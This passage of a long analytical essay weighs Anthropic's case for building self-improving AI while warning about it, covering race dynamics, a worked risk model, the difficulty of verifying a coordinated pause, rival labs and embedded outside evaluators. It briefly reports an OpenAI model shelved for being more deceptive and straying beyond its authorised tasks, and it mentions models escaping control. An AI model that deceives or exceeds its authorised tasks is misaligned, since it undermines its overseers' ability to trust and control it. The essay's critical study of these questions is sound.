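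The public might find out too late to change anything. Six months can pass between reports, and if progress doubles in speed, that period contains a year's worth of progress at the old pace. If Anthropic determines that a model it is using internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis, but it has 30 days to do so. Anthropic reviews models before using them internally, but version 3.4 of its policy, from July, sets no minimum wait. (Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait only after the statement.) Under that version, a model could therefore spend a month helping to build its successor before the public learned why Anthropic thought this was safe.

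## Why does Anthropic build what it warns about, and does the reasoning hold?

Anthropic's leaders think that others will build dangerously powerful AI even if Anthropic doesn't, and that the world is safer with a careful company at the front of the field. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone can accept this reasoning without contradiction. But it justifies Anthropic's course only if the company removes more danger than it adds by speeding up the field, and nobody has measured either amount.

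### The case for building

The argument has four premises:

1. Others will build powerful AI anyway, and some of them are careless or would use it to impose authoritarian rule.
2. A careful company at the front of the field can push the rest towards safer practices.
3. It can stay at the front only if its models keep pace with those of its rivals.
4. The benefits of AI are too large to give up.

Anthropic has believed most of this from the start. Its seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it might prefer AI to arrive over centuries but had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for".

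In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how his "race to the top" works in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its risk reports help the public oversee the industry.

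Amodei distinguishes the race to the top from a plan to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But in the same essay he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is a plan of the second kind, with countries as the competitors instead of companies.

### Would others build it anyway?

Other companies would carry on if Anthropic stopped. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that one lab could pause immediately, but that doing so would mostly "change who the front-runner is". A pause by one lab would not start the wider public deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing.

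This probably understates what a pause would do. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, the field should slow at least a little when a leader stops, because its rivals lose a target to beat and a reason to hurry. Anthropic can't easily claim that its example strongly affects other companies' safety but hardly affects their speed.

It is also unclear who the less careful companies are. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's June report asked, "Which less cautious actors, Anthropic?" Another suggested Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers. The question matters because any company can present itself as the careful one. OpenAI's founders feared a race but entered it in 2015 because they were worried about Google. Anthropic's founders did the same six years later because they were worried about OpenAI.

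Anthropic has some evidence that it is more careful. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but considers its models "obviously less prosaically misaligned than OpenAI's", meaning they have fewer of the ordinary faults of today's models. This is an advantage, but good behaviour in today's models may not last once models build their successors.

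The danger from authoritarian states is a reason for democracies to stay ahead, but it is a weaker defence of Anthropic in particular, because it doesn't favour one American company over another. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. If that is right, it is mainly export controls that keep China behind, and Anthropic could argue for them without having one of the best models. Even if it didn't have one, the United States would still have OpenAI and Google.

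Anthropic could reply that politicians listen to it because it is successful. CA23 accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. The reply is plausible, but it makes the case for building depend on how Anthropic uses its influence.

### Can one company raise everyone's standards?

OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, since the British government had also asked AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. But even CA23, a critic, thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, which is better evidence than Amodei's stories about recruits.

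A company that leads by example can also set a bad example for others. In February 2026, Anthropic made its promise to delay dangerous models depend on its competitors, which gave them a good excuse not to promise more.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing essays by technology executives, makes a more basic objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but doesn't think Amodei should decide the pace of AI development. According to Karpf, Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself and asks for rules that benefit Anthropic, such as requiring every company to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Anthropic could also revise its proposals whenever they got in its way.

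Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access to an AI company who check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors inside some banks. Karpf points out that the government requires bank supervisors and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would work alongside people with the same skills who might earn five times as much, and would sooner or later apply for a job there. If Anthropic's backers paid the evaluators enough to prevent this, the evaluators would hardly be independent. Karpf thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it approved before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

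METR's experience at Anthropic supports part of this. METR took no payment and has publicly called the evidence in one of the company's risk reports inadequate, so it doesn't look captured. But it could not stop Anthropic from removing much of its best evidence from publication, or from dropping the check on computing power. Karpf is right that an evaluator without legal authority can examine only what the company allows.

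He is less fair about self-regulation, because Amodei asked governments in September to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. A rule that benefits Anthropic can still be a good one. A carmaker that fits seat belts early and then lobbies to make them compulsory gains an advantage over its competitors, but it also makes their passengers safer. But Anthropic has more reason to ask for rules it already follows than for rules that would slow it down, so its advice on how to test models deserves more trust than its advice on how fast to build them.

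### Does a careful company have to keep pace?

After the White House announced an accord on superintelligence with AI companies, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the remark in a list of nine criticisms, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces with Amodei's reply. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better but defended the general idea, writing that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier.

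But several companies can be at the frontier at once, so Amodei's argument is a reason to keep up with the others, not to beat them. In a footnote to his November essay, he concedes that a company can influence its rivals for the better without being in the lead, only a little less powerfully. If a close follower keeps most of the influence, Anthropic could let someone else go first and lose fairly little.

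Another reason to keep pace is that safety researchers need strong models to study. Amodei used this argument in September to explain why a pause had made little sense in 2023. The models of that time were so weak, he wrote, that studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The need for stronger models to study was a good reason for Anthropic to build them in 2023, but it is a much weaker one now, because a company that still has so much to learn from its current models doesn't urgently need a more dangerous one.

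A lead could also give Anthropic time for alignment research. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that its real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for that research. In CA23's view, Anthropic would then let AI improve itself very rapidly and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. Anthropic has not announced such a plan, although it does promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to delay when it is clearly ahead.

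Such a strategy needs a long lead, and CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month. Alignment researchers could finish a few experiments in that time, but not solve a problem the field has worked on for years. If Anthropic tried to lengthen its lead, its rivals would speed up too.

### Do the benefits justify the risk?

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he has personal reasons to think that people die when cures are delayed. Anyone who wants to slow AI down should accept that if he is right about the cures, some people will die waiting for them.

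Delaying AI by two years would delay most of its benefits by two years, whereas extinction would destroy them permanently. Amodei seems to agree, since he wrote in September that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The benefits are a strong reason to build powerful AI eventually, but a much weaker reason to build it quickly. They also don't depend on Anthropic being the one to build it.

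Anthropic has a financial interest in the answer. Karpf notes that the company was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

### A worked example

Suppose that without Anthropic, its rivals would run a 20% risk of disaster. Anthropic is more careful, so the risk is only 10% if it leads when AI becomes powerful enough to cause a disaster, and it has a 40% chance of leading. These numbers are invented, as are all the others in this example. With Anthropic in the race, the total risk is:

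0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%

Anthropic has cut the risk by four percentage points, even though it may itself cause the disaster. So someone can sincerely fear a technology and still decide to build it.

Now suppose that Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry, and that this makes every company a quarter more dangerous. Anthropic's risk rises to 12.5% and its rivals' to 25%:

0.4 × 12.5% + 0.6 × 25% = 20%

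The whole benefit has disappeared. In general, if *r* is the rivals' risk without Anthropic, *s* is Anthropic's own risk, *q* is its chance of leading and *a* is the extra danger from a faster race, the total risk is:

(1 + a) × (q × s + (1 − q) × r)

Anthropic helps only if this is less than *r*. The table gives the value of *a* at which the benefit disappears.

| Situation | Rivals' risk | Anthropic's risk | Chance that Anthropic leads | Extra danger that cancels the benefit |
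|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Anthropic is only slightly more careful | 20% | 16% | 40% | 9% |
| Anthropic leads less often | 20% | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| AI is much safer for everyone | 2% | 1% | 40% | 25% |
| Disaster is almost certain | 95% | 90% | 40% | 2% |

Whether the argument holds depends mainly on how much danger Anthropic is assumed to add by speeding everyone up. Its greater care and its chance of leading determine how much danger it can add before the argument fails. A commenter on LessWrong wrote that staying ahead reduces the risk only if a lab's advantage in alignment outweighs the acceleration it brings to the whole industry. The commenter thought Anthropic had good reasons to believe its alignment techniques were better than its competitors'.

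How dangerous AI is overall matters less than how much safer Anthropic is, proportionally, than other developers. If both risks are ten times smaller, the benefit still disappears at 25%. People who think disaster is almost certain whoever builds the technology see hardly any difference in safety between developers, so they conclude that Anthropic should stop. Soares's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have long held roughly this view.

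The example so far leaves out the race to the top. If Anthropic's influence cut its rivals' risk from 20% to 15%, the total risk would be 13% before any acceleration, and about 16% if acceleration made every developer a quarter more dangerous. Anthropic would then be doing good even in a faster race. Making its rivals one point safer helps more than making Anthropic one point safer, because the rivals lead 60% of the time.

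The numbers are also linked, which makes the decision harder. A company can raise its chance of leading by moving faster, but then its rivals move faster too. Amodei calls this "a real tension" and admits that Anthropic has navigated it imperfectly. He thinks the company's record supports the strategy overall, but it is very hard to know how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

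The example also helps explain a remark by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This could be true even if Anthropic is the most careful company. In the original example, Anthropic has a 4% chance of leading and causing a disaster. If three rivals each have a 20% chance of leading, each also has a 4% chance of leading and causing a disaster. A company that is twice as careful but twice as likely to lead is just as likely to cause a disaster.

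### Why a verified pause is hard

Anthropic wrote in June that it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. By late July, leaders at several companies were saying that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

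In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. If the others stop, it takes the lead, and if they don't, it avoids falling behind. So every company carries on, even though they would all prefer that everyone stopped. Anthropic's offer implies a more hopeful situation, which game theorists call an assurance game, where a company would willingly stop if it could be sure that the others had stopped too. Inspectors could solve an assurance game by providing that certainty. Solving a prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty large enough to leave a company that cheats worse off than if it had stopped.

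A pause in AI development would require some way to detect cheating. Favaro and Clark write that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A large data centre is visible from the air, but it may look much the same whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and Anthropic uses the same kinds of chips for both. The reward for cheating would also be large, because a company that secretly continued "could inherit the lead".

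Self-improving AI makes it harder for inspectors to verify a pause in training large models. Claude can look for better algorithms in small experiments, which use far less computing power than a full training run. A company could keep its promise not to train a large model and still spend the pause finding ways to make the next one much better.

The companies would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. They might agree to pause when AI had doubled the pace of progress, but METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic varied so much with the assumptions that a company that wanted to continue could easily find a credible one below a factor of two.

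Favaro and Clark point to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. They add that such arrangements took decades to build and "we don't have that long". In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) argues that even this understates the difficulty, because the June report never mentions China. He writes that a global pause will be out of reach without Beijing.

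Amodei discussed China in September, but he put coordination among democracies before coordination with authoritarian governments. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that risks this large require oversight beyond any one coalition, and recommends designing verification that works between rivals who don't trust each other. This seems right, because those rivals most need inspections, and a system that depends on trust would be least useful to them.

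Monitoring chips is the most promising way to enforce a pause. Goldstein thinks a pause cannot be enforced without monitoring the supply chain, but the chip industry is unusually easy to monitor because TSMC in Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips. Anthropic can hardly call such monitoring impossible, because it tells Congress that controlling chips is the best way to hold China back. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them from a rival, they can probably also track many of the chips the rival has agreed not to use for training.

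### What does the offer cost Anthropic?

No system exists that could verify a global pause, so for now Anthropic can continue at full speed without going back on its offer to pause. Its wording, "We expect that we would", is also weaker than "we will". A company that had no intention of stopping could make the same offer, so the offer is poor evidence of sincerity.

A coordinated slowdown might suit Anthropic. If everyone stopped at the same time, the leading companies would keep their lead, and Amodei wrote that pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a long pause would be expensive for a company whose share price reflects expectations of enormous growth.

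The offer still has some value, because it gives politicians and rivals something to hold Anthropic to. One commenter on LessWrong found it "pretty heartening" that the company was in effect asking to be stopped if everyone else was stopped too. Another replied that Anthropic could surely do more by itself, and suggested letting anyone who invested $100 billion sue if the company broke or changed its Responsible Scaling Policy within five years. This may have been half a joke, but Anthropic can currently rewrite the policy, and the right to sue would make breaking or changing it expensive.

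Anthropic also said in June that its research institute would help develop the systems a credible pause would need. The money and people it devotes to this work are a better measure of its sincerity than the offer, because a company that secretly feared a verified pause would have little reason to make one possible.

### The duty to change the circumstances

Soares argues that even if others would build the technology anyway and Anthropic would do it more safely, the company has a duty to try extremely hard to change the circumstances it uses as an excuse. The argument is powerful because it accepts most of Anthropic's case.

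No organisation meets the standard of doing everything in its power. A more useful test is whether Anthropic makes real sacrifices to make a slower race possible. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed several expensive decisions from the past year. Some of them, such as the strong safeguards against biological weapons and the delay of Claude Mythos Preview, made Anthropic's own products safer but did little to change the race. Others are directly relevant to Soares's test. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety, when regulation was unpopular, and Amodei says the company wanted a stronger version than the one that passed. It also supports export controls on chips.

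In July, Amodei and Clark signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by Willison). This is close to what Soares wants, although signing a statement requires little sacrifice.

In January, Anthropic had been much more cautious about regulation. Amodei wanted "limited rules" while people learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, concluded that Amodei was affirming that he would race, because Amodei had written that others would go ahead regardless. Amodei says the acceleration since the summer and the attacks by OpenAI's agents changed his mind. People should change their minds when the evidence changes, but waiting for stronger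 evidence is convenient for a company that profits in the meantime.

The draft federal AI bill that Anthropic shared with a few congressional offices is harder to defend. After it leaked in October, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas like pacing were "so new" that the company was still working out whether they could become policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company shows lawmakers what it is asking for when it circulates a bill.

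Pacing was not a very new idea by then. Amodei had signed the July statement, and in early September the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws published a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) calling on the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Drafting a good law takes time, and Amodei did propose legal speed limits in November, but a company that felt the duty Soares describes would probably have included at least a rough version in its first draft.

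Soares also wants Anthropic's leaders to be franker with the public. He criticises Amodei for a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares says Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation. Amodei has not hidden the danger, having written long essays about it, but far more people watch television than read them. He needs voters to know about the danger if he wants politicians to slow everyone down.

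Anthropic has spent money and political capital pushing for rules for the whole industry, which is enough to pass a modest version of Soares's test. It fails the version Soares proposes because, until autumn 2026, it did much less to slow the race than to keep up in it.

### Hypocrisy or a gamble?

Anthropic looks more like a gambler than a hypocrite on most of the evidence, although *The MisAnthropic Statement* suggests hypocrisy by contrasting the company's warnings with its conduct. A hypocrite professes beliefs he doesn't hold, or demands that others follow rules he exempts himself from, whereas a gambler can believe everything he professes and still do something terrible because he has misjudged the odds.

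Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, five years before he had a company to promote. According to the record on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that the idea that extinction warnings are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", since the concerns go back decades. Krueger described AI companies' chief executives as desperate people a few years from building something that scares them. He said they would like someone to defuse the race but generally don't believe it is possible.

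Anthropic's leaders could be sincere and still have the odds badly wrong, because people who grow rich and important by building AI have strong motives to believe that they are the right people to build it. One LessWrong commenter thinks Anthropic's leaders have deceived themselves in this way, partly because of money and power and partly because they hope to be "the greatest heroes in history".

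If Anthropic is making its bet in good faith, it would want to know early if the bet was going badly. Its detailed risk reports and its decision to give METR access are signs that it does, but its decision to drop the check on how it divides its computing power is a sign that it doesn't.

Even a well-judged gamble may be wrong if the gambler is staking other people's lives. In the original example, Anthropic lowers everyone's risk from 20% to 16%, and it could argue that people would agree to this if asked. But many would prefer a third option, in which nobody runs the risk yet, and no single company can offer that.

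Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This goes further than the conditional promises in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

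## Do Anthropic's rivals do the same, and why single it out?

Anthropic's main rivals are also automating their AI research, and OpenAI has been more explicit than Anthropic about wanting to automate it fully. *The MisAnthropic Statement* names only Anthropic because Anthropic markets itself on safety. That is a good reason to accuse the company of hypocrisy, but a weaker reason to think it is more dangerous than the others.

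### OpenAI's goals and warnings

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two internal goals: an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to meet them. Anthropic's leaders have forecast when AI will be able to build its successor, but they haven't published a target date for Claude to do it. If the charge of racing depends on a stated goal, it is easier to make against OpenAI.

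OpenAI also warns about what it is building. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority (Fortune, 2023). The center also lists Anthropic president Daniela Amodei, Google DeepMind chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, and a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI among the signatories.

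In early September 2026, OpenAI published what *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) calls "a weekend's worth of concerned blog posts". Within days, it told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories' sentence about Anthropic warning and racing would also describe OpenAI that week quite well.

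*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) noted that chief executives of several frontier AI companies called for a slowdown that month. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving GPT-6.1, like Anthropic's decision not to sell Mythos Preview, held back a product but did not necessarily slow the research inside the company.

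### How fast OpenAI's models are improving

On 22 November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers often convert this into perplexity, which is easier to picture:

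perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. This is the same uncertainty as guessing among four equally likely options. Both numbers fall as a model gets better.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas researchers use to predict loss from computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

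This doesn't mean OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast, or that OpenAI has overtaken Anthropic, whose progress METR estimated had roughly doubled. METR based its estimate on test scores and OpenAI's figure is based on loss, and nobody has a fixed rate for converting one into the other. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, so some of the improvement could come from training on more code. And the figures don't show how much of the improvement AI caused. But OpenAI wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so it evidently expects automated research to matter soon.

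According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*, OpenAI called on other developers to publish the same figures and proposed using them to pace AI development. So Anthropic is not the only company that publishes awkward evidence about its own speed.

### Google DeepMind and the start-ups

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

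But in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu called RSI a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts could be true if Kavukcuoglu uses the term as broadly as Amodei does. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster, since four releases a year that each add five points to a score bring the same gain as two that each add ten. But if Google's progress has sped up since October, its report was out of date within weeks.

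For some start-ups, self-improvement is the whole business. Ricursive Intelligence, whose founders had used AI to design chips at Google, raised $300 million in January 2026 to build AI that designs better chips, which would then be used to train better AI. Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, founded Recursive Superintelligence to automate AI research itself. These companies are open about their goal, but they have far less computing power than Anthropic, so they are less likely to reach full RSI first.

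Leaders at the big American companies have generally not supported a halt. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. According to the institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but none of these companies' leaders had. Of the eight developers the indicator covers, only the Chinese company Z.ai had a chief executive who signed. More leaders, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supported the milder statement on pacing in July 2026.

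### Is Anthropic really different?

The organisers write in the preamble to *The MisAnthropic Statement* that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". This is slightly too strong, because OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever left to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. But no other company that sells leading models emphasises safety as much as Anthropic does. Nolan reports that Daniela Amodei stressed its "safety-first" culture from the stage at Nasdaq even on the day of the share sale.

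The date also gave the organisers a reason to name Anthropic, which was the first company focused solely on AI to go public (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). In September, OpenAI was preparing to list too. If the organisers publish nothing comparable when OpenAI goes public, their choice of target will look less principled.

Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic included its in-house chip team, its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing.

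Anthropic's rivals probably do most of these things too. But Anthropic asks people to trust it because it is not an ordinary AI company, so the excuse that it behaves like one is weak.

Anthropic differs from its rivals in other ways. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic supports export controls on chips, while OpenAI is dropping its support for them, and that Anthropic refuses to sell to companies based in China. He concludes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Someone who agrees with him could sign the statement and still prefer Anthropic to all its rivals.

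### Does a company that discloses more attract more blame?

Much of the critics' evidence comes from documents that Anthropic published or from outsiders it let in. For example, the company wrote in its amended S-1 filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated research. Mowshowitz (2026) called the sentence highly scary in *AI #193* and wrote, "Anthropic is warning us." Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety accused the company of pitching self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, as Constantin reported.

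xAI has given its critics much less to quote. When it launched Grok 4 in 2025, Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, complained that it had published no documentation of its safety testing, according to Futurism. So secrecy also attracts blame. But a complaint about missing documents is usually less damaging than a quotation in which a company admits that its research may soon outrun its safety work.

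Anthropic has also been criticized for warning about AI's dangers. After its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears of AI, David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", 404 Media reported. Sacks thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger to get rules that suit it. Many of the statement's signatories object to Anthropic because they think the danger is real and the company is making it worse.

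Sacks's accusation doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell are worried too. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or higher.

The Next Web drew a similar lesson from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which signed deals with competitors willing to accept fewer restrictions. The site concluded that being the safety-conscious company makes Anthropic a target.

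If honesty hurts a company more than silence does, companies will publish less. A factory that publishes its emissions shouldn't look worse than one that never measures them, although publishing doesn't make the air cleaner. Critics could reduce the problem by demanding the same evidence from every developer. The signatories don't do this, although several of them have spent years criticising other AI companies.

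### Does a safety reputation change the risk?

If Anthropic and OpenAI trained identical models and used them in the same way with the same safeguards, the models would be equally likely to escape control, even though Anthropic's reputation would make it the bigger hypocrite.

Still, a reputation can affect what a company is able to build. According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Some of them would probably have refused to help any other company build stronger models. A trusted company might also find it easier to persuade lawmakers that its own checks are good enough. In both cases, a reputation for safety would help Anthropic move faster or avoid scrutiny, and the signatories would be right to treat that reputation as part of the danger.

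A reputation for safety can also make a company safer. Employees who joined because of safety are more likely to object or resign when something goes wrong, as Jacob Coxon did. Customers and staff who chose Anthropic for its caution could also leave after a serious accident, so it has more to lose than a company that never promised to be careful.

Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI law is a useful test of whether its reputation lets it escape scrutiny. Mowshowitz and Calvin both criticised the draft in public. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's reputation didn't protect it from criticism by people who follow AI policy closely, though a busy member of Congress might be more easily swayed by it.

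Some of those people now dispute that reputation. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He probably said so because people sometimes assume that it is.

### What do the signatories jointly object to?

The signatories include leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, and the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon. They also include people who build or invest in open AI models, which anyone can download and modify.

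If Anthropic responded to the statement by publishing everything it knows about automating AI research, nobody could accuse it of trying to keep the technology for itself. Supporters of open AI might be delighted, but PauseAI would be horrified, because many more groups could attempt RSI. If Anthropic instead persuaded governments to ban RSI everywhere, PauseAI would celebrate, but Verdon would have helped to bring about something he strongly opposes.

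So the signatories can't jointly be arguing that nobody should build self-improving AI. They can agree that Anthropic shouldn't warn about it while racing to build it, and that no single company should control it. According to Constantin, Dan Hendrycks said they all worry about companies that come to believe their "own dominance is the greater good". Their shared objection is to Anthropic's power and its excuses for seeking it, and it would apply to almost any technology that gave one company so much power.

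Such an alliance isn't dishonest. Environmentalists and people who hate government spending can oppose the same dam, even if they would never agree on what to do with the river. But some of these allies were recently on opposite sides. In September, Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog The Midas Project, published *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), which accused industry insiders of promoting the idea that AI is best left unregulated. Two months later, he signed the same statement as the founder of e/acc, a movement hostile to most AI regulation.

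The variety of signatories is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but much weaker evidence that RSI is dangerous, because some of them doubt that it is. More than 100 people took a clearer position on the day of the share sale, gathering outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on RSI, and Coxon spoke to them.

### Groups that stayed away and ties to rivals

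Hendrycks says some AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but were afraid to sign it. He named none of them, so outsiders can't check this. His claim is plausible, because some groups need Anthropic's permission to study its unreleased models, and others hope for donations from Anthropic employees who have become rich. But people often say something sympathetic when they turn down a request. A group might also have agreed that Anthropic is racing without wanting to call it unsafe.

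Some signatories have had ties to xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. Igor Babuschkin co-founded the company, and the statement's website lists this next to his name. Hendrycks was a safety adviser to xAI when it launched Grok 4 and publicly defended the company against criticism of its safety testing, according to Futurism. The website lists only his position at CAIS. He took a symbolic one-dollar salary from xAI and no shares, so he had little to gain financially from hurting a competitor.

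These ties don't show that xAI had anything to do with the statement, and the preamble accuses Anthropic's rivals of racing too. But the organisers criticise Anthropic for letting its interests shape what it tells the public, so they should have mentioned Hendrycks's role.

Published criticism of the statement, including criticism of these ties, is hard to find, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a reply. When Nolan asked about the company's split with the safety movement, a spokesperson said Anthropic had tried to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially" and that it remained true to its vision.

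Anthropic had answered a similar charge in September, after Coxon accused it of gambling with people's lives. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It also said its Responsible Scaling Policy set out when to slow development, although since February its promises to delay had depended largely on its competitors. Its openness about the risks supports the signatories' claim that it warns about self-improving AI, and strong safeguards would count against the charge of recklessness, but neither is evidence against the charge that it is racing to build self-improving AI first.

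## What did Anthropic change after the statement?

On 30 November 2026, twelve days after *The MisAnthropic Statement* went online, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model. He also promised that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. The wait is short, and Amodei calls it an experiment, but it applies whatever Anthropic's rivals do, unlike the Responsible Scaling Policy's promises to delay.

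### The September plan

In September, Amodei proposed three steps towards "pacing", which means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Each frontier company would let outside experts work inside it as evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, although compliance would be hard to verify.

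The evaluators were the only measure Anthropic took on by itself. It could do this without anyone's agreement, but the measure didn't require it to slow down, since evaluators can monitor a company without limiting its speed. They matter mainly because they let outsiders check the company's other promises, and in September Anthropic had made few firm promises about its speed.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk to employees. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. A team from METR started in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they check. Accenture's position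 is more awkward than METR's because it earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI.

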